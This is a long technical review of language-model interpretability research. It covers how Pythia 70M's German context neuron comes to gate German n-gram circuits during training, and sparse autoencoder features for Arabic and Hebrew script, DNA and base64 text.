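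The correlation of the models' predictions with word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlation with bigram probability and then with the probabilities of longer n-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. When word frequency had its strongest influence, frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This share then fell, but remained at least half even in the largest models.

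Pythia 70M, by contrast, learned the German trigrams at about the same time as everything else. The two results are compatible because Michaelov and colleagues counted n-grams of whole words, while the German trigrams consist of tokens, and three tokens can be the pieces of a single German word. The correlations also describe a model's predictions as a whole, so a model whose predictions mostly follow word frequencies can still have learned some easy completions in which the first two tokens almost determine the third.

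The two studies differ more in what they can detect. Michaelov and colleagues tracked predictions, so they would probably have missed the connection between L3N669 and the trigrams even if they had tested German, because it formed while the loss on those trigrams hardly changed. Similar phases across three architectures therefore do not imply similar circuits. Mamba and RWKV may have reached the same n-gram predictions through different circuits, and a single model may change the circuit it uses during training.

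The German timeline comes from one training run, but Van der Wal and colleagues provide some reason to expect roughly the same timing in others. Across their seeds and model sizes, most measures of linguistic ability began to improve around step 1,000 and settled around step 10,000. They also divided training into five stages according to statistics of the weights. In the 70M models, the second stage began at about step 6,000 and the third at about step 28,000, with little variation between seeds. The second stage began shortly after most of the temporary German neurons had disappeared, and the third began soon after the trigrams started to depend on L3N669. This could easily be coincidence, since nobody has linked these stages to particular circuits.

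Small Pythia models also get worse at some tasks between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the 410M model does not. Most of the growth in dependence on L3N669 happens in the same period. Studying the 410M model could therefore show whether the connection also forms without this decline.

Researchers could check more directly whether a large temporary group always appears, and whether the neuron that eventually matters most already stands out at step 3,000, by using the nine additional 70M runs, which each have the same 154 checkpoints. They would have to search for German neurons again in every run, because the runs start from different weights and neurons with the same number don't correspond to each other.

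## Why the model comes to depend on the German neuron

Pythia 70M could complete the German trigrams long before the completions depended on L3N669. The loss on those trigrams hardly changed while the dependence grew. Training adjusts weights to lower the loss, so it is puzzling that the dependence formed. Quirke and colleagues suggest an explanation but leave the question open.

### Performance, dependence and benefit

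The puzzle involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. Performance is how well the model predicts a text, as measured by its loss. Dependence is how much that loss rises when researchers disable (ablate) a component. Benefit is how much worse the model would be if training had never built the connection. Ablation measures dependence but not benefit, because the model's other weights have already adapted to the neuron.

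A single invented unit shows how dependence can grow while performance stays the same. Let $s$ be the strength of the evidence that a German n-gram has begun, let $c$ be the context signal (1 in German, 0 in English), and let $w$ be the strength of the connection between them. The unit's output is

$$u=\max\big(0,\; s+w(c-1)\big).$$

In German text $c=1$, so the output is $s$ for any $w$. Pinning the context neuron at its English value makes $c=0$, and the output falls to $s-w$ (or to zero, if $w$ is larger than $s$). With $s=1$, this ablation has no effect when $w=0$ and reduces the output to zero when $w=1$. Training could move $w$ from 0 to 1 without changing the loss on German trigrams.

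By the same reasoning, the loss on German trigrams does not favor any value of $w$ over another. If training reliably increases $w$, something other than this loss must cause the increase.

### Less interference from English

Quirke and colleagues suspect that depending on the German neuron reduces interference. If the model stores German n-grams in superposition, the units that complete them also activate weakly on unrelated text. If these units also require German context, they don't activate on English text. Researchers still dispute the extent of superposition.

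In the invented unit, suppose some English phrase overlaps with the German n-gram and produces a false signal of 0.3.

| Text | $s$ | $c$ | Output, $w=0$ | Output, $w=0.1$ | Output, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, n-gram present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, false signal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| English, false signal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the unit adds 10 times its output to the logit of a German word ending. Without the gate, the English phrase raises that logit by 3, which multiplies the odds of the ending by about 20. If the ending's probability was 0.0005, it becomes 0.01, and the loss on the correct English token rises by about 0.01. The full gate removes this error but doesn't affect false signals within German text.

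A higher threshold could do the same job without context only if every false signal were weaker than every true one. Suppose true n-grams produce signals between 0.7 and 1.3, and English phrases produce false ones of up to 0.8. No threshold can separate these, but a gate with $w=1$ silences all the English ones and leaves the German ones unchanged.

The benefit would therefore appear on text that is not German, which the loss on German trigrams does not measure. Quirke and colleagues also tracked the loss on English, but a worthwhile benefit could be too small to see there. If German makes up 0.1% of the training text and English 97%, reducing the loss by 0.001 per English token lowers the average loss about as much as reducing it by 1 per German token. Other changes in the English loss would easily hide a reduction of 0.001.

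They also describe the possible purpose as "internal memory management", which suggests a slightly different benefit. Once a gate keeps German completions out of English text, the same neurons can take part in English n-grams with less risk of confusion. The model might then store more n-grams in those neurons, so the gate could increase superposition even though it reduces interference. The benefit might then appear as better predictions of English n-grams unrelated to German.

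Quirke and colleagues call all of this speculation. They did not test it, and no later study appears to have done so.

The dependence could also have grown without benefiting the model. The completions may at first have depended on the early German neurons as a group, so ablating any one had little effect. As the others took on different roles, L3N669 would have supplied a larger share of the same signal. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because most of the other neurons had stopped separating the languages by step 5,000, while ablating L3N669 hardly affected the trigrams until about step 20,000. But combinations of neurons could have carried the signal in between. Ablating all the information about German at step 10,000, wherever it is stored, would show whether the completions already depended on it.

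### Abilities that arrive in steps

The gradual growth of the connection also bears on the quantization hypothesis. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call the discrete pieces of a model's abilities quanta. Some are useful more often than others, and training acquires the most useful first. If the $k$-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then a model that has learned the first $n$ still has an avoidable loss of roughly

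$$L_n-L_\infty\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\;\approx\;\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a smooth curve, even though each quantum arrives in a jump.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that behaves this way. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stays flat and then drops, but the drops come at different times, so the average loss falls smoothly.

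The evidence from language models is less clear. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several. They suggest that several quanta contribute to predicting a token of the second kind. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any gradual improvement could be the sum of steps not yet separated. They say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

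The German circuit does not fit the hypothesis easily. Learning a quantum lowers the loss, but the connection brought no visible improvement on the trigrams. To count as a quantum, it would have to lower the loss elsewhere, perhaps on English text. The basic model also treats quanta as independent, but a connection between two circuits can only form once both exist. Michaud and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that quanta may depend on one another in a hierarchy.

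None of this refutes the hypothesis, because a smooth average can hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by tracking the loss on each predicted token separately and calculating how much of its change came from movement along particular directions in weight space. They then grouped tokens with similar histories in a small model trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by ordinary loss never isolated the skill of carrying a digit, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they grouped by the loss along single directions, the best group reached 97%.

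In a 40-million-parameter model of English, they also found that movement along a single direction raised the loss on some groups of tokens and lowered it on others. Similarly, movement in one direction might make the completion of a German trigram worse while movement in another makes it better, leaving its total loss flat. But this method needs frequent checkpoints. The addition experiment measured the loss every 20 steps, while most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

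In other theories, learning is gradual from the start. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a model in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. The version by Michaud and colleagues seems to be a limiting case of this model. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compares toy networks with and without superposition. The network without it learned 1,024 features in order of importance, while the errors on all of them fell together in the network with it. If the German completions share neurons, we might expect their gates to develop together too. But both theories concern learning that lowers the loss, so neither explains why $w$ should grow.

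### What the warm-up can explain

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate warm-up helped cause the early transition. If it did, the two original circuits may not naturally form suddenly, and the gradual growth of the connection is less unusual. The warm-up cannot directly explain that growth, most of which happened long after the warm-up ended.

The closest experiment concerns the readout. In the small models that He and colleagues trained, multiplying the readout's learning rate by four halved the step at which its features typically peaked, from 128 to 64 and then from 64 to 32. We would expect this if timing depends on the sum of all learning rates so far. During a linear warm-up of $W$ steps, that sum after $t$ steps, measured in steps at the peak rate, is

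$$\int_0^t \frac{\tau}{W}\,d\tau=\frac{t^2}{2W},$$

so a rate four times as high reaches the same sum in half as many steps.

He and colleagues also trained a model with the warm-up halved to 715 steps, and the peak stayed at step 64. This is only weak evidence against an effect of the warm-up. By the same formula, halving $W$ should move the peak only to about step 45 ($64/\sqrt2$), and the experiment could easily have missed that shift because there was no checkpoint between steps 32 and 64.

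Another reason for the two circuits to appear together is that both need information from earlier tokens, one to track the surrounding language and the other to complete trigrams. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. From about step 16 to step 256, the models became more alike as they learned overall word frequencies. From then until about step 2,000, they became less alike as each started to use context in its own way. It therefore makes sense that neither circuit appeared much before step 256.

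The learning rate was still rising for most of this period, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may have affected their results too. They also found less agreement between seeds on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. They tested only English, but German tokens are rare in the Pile, so the German circuit could differ considerably between runs.

### Plateaus at shorter n-grams

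Sudden transitions can also occur without a warm-up. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studied a task in which every sequence follows its own randomly chosen n-gram statistics. The model has to work out those statistics from the sequence by finding earlier occurrences of the most recent tokens and counting what came next. It can match only the last token, which gives bigram predictions, or the last two, which gives trigram predictions.

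Varre and colleagues proved that solutions using shorter n-grams are near-stationary points of the loss, meaning that the gradient there is almost zero. The gradient with respect to a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v\big(p_\theta(v\mid x)-p(v\mid x)\big)\frac{\partial\ln p_\theta(v\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $p$ is the true probability. Each term multiplies an error by the sensitivity of the prediction to the weight.

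For example, suppose "c" follows "ab" 90% of the time and "db" 10% of the time, and the two pairs are equally common. A model that uses only the "b" does best by predicting "c" with 50% probability, which is 40 percentage points too low after "ab" and 40 too high after "db". If a small change to any weight affects both predictions equally, the errors cancel and the gradient is zero.

To improve on the bigram solution, the model has to use the token before "b". In that solution, the attention head that could fetch this token outputs nothing, and the next layer does not use its output. Changing only the head or only the next layer has no effect on the model's predictions, so training stalls until the model drifts far enough from this solution.

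Varre and colleagues observed these plateaus in a two-layer attention model with a vocabulary of five tokens. Both heads in the first layer initially spread their attention evenly, then shifted it to the previous token. After a long plateau, one head shifted its attention to the token before that, and the loss dropped again. The learning rate was constant, so a warm-up did not cause these sudden changes.

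This theory makes it plausible that Pythia's early transition was natural, but it applies only loosely to the German n-grams. "Vorschläge" has the same spelling in every text, so Pythia can store the completion in its weights and doesn't need to count earlier examples. The proof also covers a simplified model without MLP neurons, in the limit of infinitely long sequences. It describes the points where training can stall but doesn't show how training leaves them.

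The theory may even explain why the connection to L3N669 developed without a jump. Training stalls at the bigram solution because two missing parts are useless without each other. Both parts of the German circuit already existed by step 10,000, so even a weak connection between them would have an immediate effect. In the invented unit, $w=0.1$ reduces the false English signal from 0.3 to 0.2. Training could then strengthen the connection gradually, without a plateau. This explanation goes beyond what Varre and colleagues proved, and it assumes that reducing interference is worthwhile.

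### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The effect of the warm-up is the easiest to test. Researchers could train Pythia 70M for a few thousand steps with warm-ups of 715, 1,430 and 2,860 steps, saving checkpoints often. If the sum of learning rates determines the timing, a transition at step 512 with the 1,430-step warm-up should move to about step 362 with the 715-step warm-up and about step 724 with the 2,860-step one. If the transition stays at the same step, or depends mainly on the amount of text the model has seen, the warm-up is a poor explanation.

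To test the interference explanation, researchers need to set L3N669 to its German value while the model reads English. Holding it at its English average in English text changes little, because any gates are already closed. They could pass the German value only to the later layers, leaving the neuron's direct contribution to the logits unchanged. If the gates block false signals, German completions should become more likely where they make no sense. This effect should be much larger at the end of training than at step 10,000. The test would show only what the gates block in the finished model. A model that never developed gates might have limited interference another way, such as with higher thresholds.

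To measure the benefit itself, researchers would have to prevent the connection from forming. They could continue training two copies of the model from step 10,000. In one copy, the later layers would always receive L3N669's English value, while the neuron's direct route to the logits would work normally. The other copy would train without this restriction. Most of the dependence had developed by step 90,000 in the original run, and training each copy to that step would take about 285 GPU-hours, based on the training time that Biderman and colleagues report.

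A higher final loss on English in the restricted model, especially on phrases that weakly trigger German completions, would support the interference explanation. Equal losses would suggest that the dependence was a by-product, provided that no other neuron had taken over the role of L3N669. To check this, researchers would need to search the restricted model for new German neurons. If the trigrams depended on one, training would have rebuilt the dependence through another neuron, which would be hard to explain if the dependence had no benefit.

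## Dictionary features for Arabic, Hebrew, German and DNA

L3N669 is convenient to study because it separates German from English so well on its own. Many context features may have no such neuron. A model can also represent Arabic by raising the activations of some neurons and lowering those of others, even if each of those neurons also responds to unrelated text. Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such patterns and found features for Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences in a model with only 512 MLP neurons.

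### From 512 neurons to thousands of features

The model has one layer and was trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. Bricken and colleagues ran it on more text from the Pile and trained autoencoders on about 8 billion of the resulting MLP activations. Each activation is a vector $x$ of 512 numbers, one per neuron, for a single token. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The researchers most closely studied A/1, a dictionary with 4,096 features. A/1/3450 is feature 3450 in that dictionary.

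The autoencoder first computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ contains the pattern of neuron activations that one feature responds to, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

$$\hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

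Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1 with one coefficient for each neuron. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the second term, 4,096 directions could typically reproduce 512 numbers in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless.

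The penalty favors giving a recurring pattern its own direction. Suppose Arabic text adds a vector of length 5 to the neuron activations. One feature pointing exactly that way can reproduce it with an activation of 5. Two features at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to the vector, would each need an activation of about 3.5, for a total of 7.1. The single feature has a smaller penalty, so learning it lowers the loss if Arabic is common enough in the data. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every direction longer and every activation smaller.

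The penalty also shrinks the activations slightly. If a feature is present alone with strength $a$, the loss is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero when $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The autoencoder therefore sets weak activations to zero, and these might include the first signs that a passage has changed language.

The autoencoder's training uses neither labels for which tokens are Arabic nor the model's predictions. If a feature that responds to Arabic also makes the model more likely to predict Arabic tokens, the agreement is evidence about the model, because training did not enforce it.

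The reconstruction is incomplete, however. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with A/1's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP normally provides. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses autoencoders to study how multilingual models choose a language, points out that no experiment on features can detect what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Removing every Arabic feature could still leave some information about Arabic in the part of the activations that the autoencoder misses.

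### When the Arabic feature is active

Feature A/1/3450 responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because the script is easy to test for. Arabic characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a program can recognise them by number.

Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues call this 81% share specificity, and it corresponds to precision in the probing experiments. So the feature is active about 3,300 times as often on Arabic-script tokens as on other tokens. High precision is much harder to reach on ordinary text like this than on the balanced data used for L3N669. But Arabic script is easier to detect than German, because a single token usually identifies it.

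The feature's precision rises with its activation. When it is barely active, 25% of the tokens it activates on are Arabic, about 190 times their share of the training text. Above an activation of 5, 98% are Arabic. The weak activations might be due to interference from other features, or to a slight angle between the learned direction and the one the model uses. Bricken and colleagues consider the strong activations more important, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. Most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text.

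A/1/3450 does not respond to every Arabic token. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was active on exactly those five. Other features respond to some of the tokens produced when the tokenizer splits a character. So even in the dictionary, no single feature represents Arabic script completely, and someone who removed only A/1/3450 would underestimate how much the model uses the script.

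To measure precision and coverage together, Bricken and colleagues gave each token a score for how strongly the text ending there suggests Arabic script. For a string $s$, the score is

$$\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

The score is about 6.6 if every character in the string is Arabic, because $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ is then set to 1. If any character is not Arabic, the probability is set to $10^{-10}$ and the score is about −16. The score is calculated for strings of different lengths that end at the current token, and the highest result is kept. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with this score, with negative values set to zero.

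### What the Arabic feature does to predictions

Most tokens have logit weights near zero for A/1/3450. A separate, much smaller group has clearly positive weights, largely Arabic characters and the pieces from which the tokenizer builds them. When the feature is active, it therefore makes Arabic continuations more likely, much as L3N669 directly raises the logits of common German tokens.

Logit weights can be misleading if the feature is too weak to matter or active only where other features rule out the same tokens. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues removed the feature's contribution while running the model on real text. They ran the model as far as the MLP, subtracted $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the neuron activations at every token, and then ran the rest of the model. This leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part the autoencoder cannot reconstruct.

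In one short passage where the feature was active on every token, removing it made the model worse at predicting all the tokens in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. This makes sense, because anything that makes Arabic characters more likely makes punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts less likely. The effects were larger where the feature was more active.

Removing the feature sets its activation to zero, its usual value in English. Quirke and colleagues similarly fixed L3N669 at its English average, but the result here is easier to interpret because the one-layer model has no later layers whose output could change in response to a zero that signals English.

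Bricken and colleagues also tried the opposite, pinning the feature at a high value in text with no Arabic. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held A/1/3450 at the highest activation they had observed. They report that the text generated in such experiments matches the interpretation of the pinned feature, which in this case means Arabic script instead of more numbers.

Pinning the feature demonstrates its effect vividly but provides less evidence than removing it. At an activation of 5, a logit weight of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 150 relative to a token with zero weight. We would therefore expect the logit weights alone to produce Arabic output when the feature is held at its maximum on every token. The removal experiment shows that the feature also matters at the activations it has in real Arabic text.

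### Why no neuron matches it

The direction of the Arabic script feature A/1/3450 has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude for 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. If the autoencoder had simply rediscovered a neuron that already detects Arabic, the direction would have a coefficient of 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. Because the model's neurons use ReLU, their activations can't fall below zero, so a negative coefficient means that the feature lowers a neuron's activation from the level it would otherwise have. Lower than usual activity in certain neurons is therefore part of what identifies Arabic script in this model.

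A neuron could still track Arabic closely even if the coefficients are spread out, so Bricken and colleagues also searched by activity. Among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, they found Arabic script only once, for a neuron whose other examples were 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. They also found that, over about 40 million examples, the neuron whose activation correlates most with the feature is number 489. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for a very small share of its activity. Its highest logit weights are also mainly for tokens in other languages, including Russian and Korean.

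Bricken and colleagues explain the mixed neuron by noting that languages are almost mutually exclusive, which makes it natural to store them in superposition with each other. The dedicated language neurons in Pythia are consistent with this explanation. A model with 512 neurons has far less room for such neurons than Pythia 70M, which has 12,288, and a neuron dedicated to Arabic script may help the smaller model too little to be learned.

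Like most of the dictionary features, the Arabic feature is spread across many neurons. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that about 4% of the features each correspond well to a single neuron, and another 4% to a group of two to ten neurons. The other 92% correspond to dense combinations of neurons.

The features are also easier to interpret than the neurons. One of the researchers rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The ratings measured how well the examples and the logit weights fit a single description. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means the rater could not form a hypothesis. The test is limited because it used a single rater from the team, but the gap is very large.

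### Hebrew, DNA and the meaning of a weak correlation

Bricken and colleagues repeated most of these tests for Hebrew script and for DNA, which appears in text as long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The last column refers to the most similar feature in a second model.

| Feature | Correlation with its score | Most correlated neuron | Correlation with match in second model |
|---|---|---|---|
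| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | 489, a mixture of languages | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script, A/1/416 | 0.55 | 489, the same neuron | 0.92 |
| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.80 | 67, rarely active on DNA | 0.92 |

It would be easy to conclude that the Hebrew feature is a much poorer detector than the DNA feature. But a correlation combines several things. Suppose that a feature is either on or off, that the context makes up a share $p$ of all tokens, that the feature is active on a share $q$, and that both are true of a share $j$. If $p$ and $q$ are small, the correlation is

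$$r=\frac{j-pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}\approx\frac{j}{\sqrt{pq}}=\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}.$$

A correlation of 0.55 could therefore come from a feature that is active only on Hebrew but misses 70% of it, or from one that is active on all Hebrew but has 70% of its activations on other text. The second case would be a serious problem for the claim that the feature is monosemantic, while the first would only mean that other features also help represent Hebrew.

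Variation in activation strength also lowers the correlation. Suppose a feature is active on every token of a rare context and nowhere else, and its activations in that context have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its correlation with a yes-or-no label for the context is then about $\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$, which is 0.71 when $\sigma$ equals $\mu$. A perfect detector with very uneven activations could therefore score lower than the Arabic feature.

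For Hebrew, the distribution of activations suggests that missed tokens are a large part of the explanation. The feature is quite specific to Hebrew at high activations, but responds weakly to other languages with their own scripts. Another feature, A/1/1016, is active on a token that begins most Hebrew characters, and it predicts the rest of the character.

The score also wrongly counts spaces and punctuation within a Hebrew sentence as non-Hebrew, because those characters belong to other Unicode ranges. Some of the feature's strong activations are on these characters. These activations lower its correlation, but they are among the best evidence that it tracks the context, since a feature that only recognised Hebrew letters would not be expected to respond to a comma.

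The DNA score has the same weakness. It compares a token's probability in a random string of the four DNA letters, each with probability ¼, with how common the token is in general. "CAT" would have a probability of 1 in 64 in such a string, far above its frequency in ordinary text, so it would score high even if it came from "CAT scan". To limit such errors, Bricken and colleagues scored groups of at least two tokens, but the score still misses DNA written with spaces, as in "TGG AGT".

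In a sample of cases where the DNA feature and the score disagreed, the feature correctly indicated DNA in all but two. It was also active on the opening of "5'-TCT", where "5'-" is a conventional label for one end of a strand, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. In one case, the feature was inactive at the start of a sequence and became active on the next token. We would expect this delay if the model needs several tokens of evidence before it treats a string of capitals as DNA.

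A strong correlation is good evidence that a feature detects roughly what the score measures, but a weak one can have many causes. Someone has to read the examples where the two disagree to find out whether the feature or the score is wrong. This is practical for scripts and DNA. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because they are easy to analyse, and that most others, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no comparable score.

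### A second model and a shuffled one

To check whether A/1/3450 was an accident of one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer, B, with the same design and data but a different random seed. They then trained a dictionary on B's activations. The most similar feature in B, B/1/1334, also responds to Arabic script, and the two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91 across 41 million tokens. If anything, B's feature is cleaner at low activations.

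The logit weights of the two Arabic features have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features strongly raise the logits of Arabic tokens, but those tokens are a small part of the vocabulary, and the small weights on all the others look like noise. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this noise is interference from features in superposition. Removing it from tokens that are already very unlikely would barely reduce the training loss.

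The agreement extends beyond the features they selected. The typical feature in A/1 has an activation correlation of 0.72 with the most similar feature in B, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Two models trained on the same text thus seem to share more in their features than in their neurons. This need not hold for every dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

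Both models learned from the Pile, so the match could come from the data alone. Arabic tokens tend to occur next to other Arabic tokens, so an autoencoder might find an Arabic feature in almost any network that mixes nearby tokens. To test how much of the structure comes from the data alone, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of the trained model's weight matrices. This kept the same weight values but removed the learned connections. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model.

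Many of the resulting features responded to one token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code and LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. The researchers could not make sense of most of these. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

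This conclusion depends on reading the features, and a reader who expects nonsense from a shuffled model may stop looking for a pattern too soon. The control also provides little evidence about Arabic script in particular, since single-token features can come close to detecting a script. A more exact control would find the best Arabic feature in the shuffled model's dictionary and compare its correlation to A/1/3450's 0.74. The feature's effects on predictions are stronger evidence that the trained model uses it, because the autoencoder had no access to those effects.

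### German features

Unicode ranges cannot separate German from English, so they can't provide the simple score that made Arabic easy to test. Bricken and colleagues mention a German detector, A/0/493, in their smallest dictionary, which has 512 features. They present it as similar to a feature that another researcher, Smith, had already found, and do not run the tests on it that they ran for Arabic.

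A/0/493 can resemble L3N669 only in its direct effect on the logits. It belongs to a one-layer model, so it can raise the logits of German tokens, but there are no later neurons for it to control that could complete German n-grams. It therefore has no counterpart to L3N669's indirect effect on the 189 trigrams.

A feature labelled as German may not be a context feature. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, includes a feature that a language model labelled "references to German language or culture". It comes from the version of Pythia 70M trained on the deduplicated Pile. The feature is active on about 1 token in 20,000, and the tokens it promotes most include "performance", "papers" and "bank", none of which suggests German. It is in the first layer's MLP, which in Pythia receives only the current token, so the feature cannot detect whether the surrounding text is German.

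Smith's feature is a better candidate. In the post *Really strong features found in residual stream*, Smith trained autoencoders on the residual stream of a small Pythia model instead of its neurons. Smith's notes are unclear about the model's name, but the dictionary has about 2,000 features and is four times as wide as the stream, which fits Pythia 70M's width of 512. Smith lists one of the features under the heading "German Feature?".

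Smith used the residual stream as it leaves layer 2, counting from zero. The same vector is the input to layer 3, which contains the German neuron, L3N669. If both studies used the same version of the model, Smith's feature could be a direct input to that neuron. The feature would then be the last step before the neuron in the detection circuit, which Quirke and colleagues did not trace.

It is less certain that the feature represents context. A reader of the post described it as mostly active when the current token is clearly part of a German word, and Smith did not object. L3N669, by contrast, also separates the languages on most tokens they share. Smith's text samples were only 25 tokens long, which gave the model little context for identifying the language.

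Smith tested whether other features depend on context by removing the earlier tokens one at a time and measuring how the activation at the last token changed. For a feature that detects posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, removing the "Q" that opens a post greatly reduced the activation, so that feature does depend on context. For German, it would be better to replace all the earlier tokens with English ones, since a German passage with one word removed still contains plenty of evidence that it is German. If the feature stayed active on "die" after an English sentence, it would be responding to the token rather than the language of the text.

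Researchers could test the connection between Smith's feature and L3N669 just as easily, by subtracting the feature from the stream before layer 3 and recording the neuron's activation on German text. If the neuron turned off, the feature would be a major part of its input. If it stayed on, its activation would depend on other evidence of German, possibly including evidence in the part of the stream that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

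## Features for base64, code and other encodings

The Arabic and Hebrew features respond to scripts with their own characters, but base64 uses ordinary Latin letters and digits. It represents data such as images and encryption keys as text so that the data can pass through systems built for text. Bricken and colleagues also found base64 features in their one-layer model, and larger dictionaries contained more of them.

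### How base64 works

A base64 encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 that stands for one character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the ten digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63.

| Text | Bytes | Groups of six bits | Numbers | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| die | 01100100 01101001 01100101 | 011001 000110 100101 100101 | 25, 6, 37, 37 | ZGll |
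| three spaces | 00100000 00100000 00100000 | 001000 000010 000000 100000 | 8, 2, 0, 32 | ICAg |

An encoded key looks random, and no model can predict its characters. Recognising base64 still lowers the loss, because the model can shift probability from words to strings of base64 characters. Suppose the next token is "zF", and a model that predicts English text gives it a probability of one in a million. The loss is then 13.8. If the model instead divides its probability equally among the 4,096 possible pairs of base64 characters, the loss falls to 8.3.

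### From one feature to three

The dictionary with 512 features has a single base64 feature, A/0/45, which is active on all tokens of base64 strings. It promotes tokens such as "zc", "Ct" and "ZY" (thebasepoint, 2023). If the model generates such tokens, they keep the feature active.

The dictionary with 4,096 features has three base64 features, which together cover roughly the same tokens. A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters and A/1/2364 mainly on single digits. The logit weights helped to explain this division, which looked like a fault at first because digits have no special role in a random string. Both features promote almost the same tokens, but the digit feature gives digits much lower weights.

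This happens because the tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token. It would split "Bq89mp" into [Bq][89][mp], never into [Bq][8][9][mp]. So if the current token is a lone "8", the next character can't be a digit. This rules out 10 of the 64 characters and lowers the loss on the next character from $\ln 64\approx 4.16$ to $\ln 54\approx 3.99$, even in a perfectly random string.

The remaining feature, A/1/1544, was harder to explain because it is active on only some base64 strings. The clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Long runs of spaces are common in code as indentation. According to thebasepoint, co-author Brian Chen then ran the feature's examples through a base64 decoder, and every one turned into readable text, usually code. Bricken and colleagues report that none of the strongest examples for the letter and digit features did.

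Short readable fragments in the decoding test could be accidents. A decoder has to start at the right one of four positions, so the researchers picked the substring of each example that gave the most printable characters. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters (the basic English letters, digits and symbols), so four random base64 characters decode to three printable ones about 5% of the time. For 24 random base64 characters, the chance that every decoded character is printable is less than one in 50 million, so long readable fragments are very unlikely to be accidents.

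The model could distinguish these strings without decoding the base64. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0, so in each group of four base64 characters, three come from only half of the alphabet. The first character, for example, is always a capital letter or one of a to f. An attention layer could detect the resulting difference in token frequencies by averaging over earlier tokens. The distinction also helps with prediction, because ruling out half the characters at three of every four positions would reduce the loss by up to $3\ln 2\approx 2.1$ per group, if the model also tracked its position within the group.

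Alternatively, the model may have memorised common pieces such as "ICAg". Researchers could test this by encoding English text without spaces or common words. If the feature stayed active, it would have to depend on something more general than a few memorised pieces.

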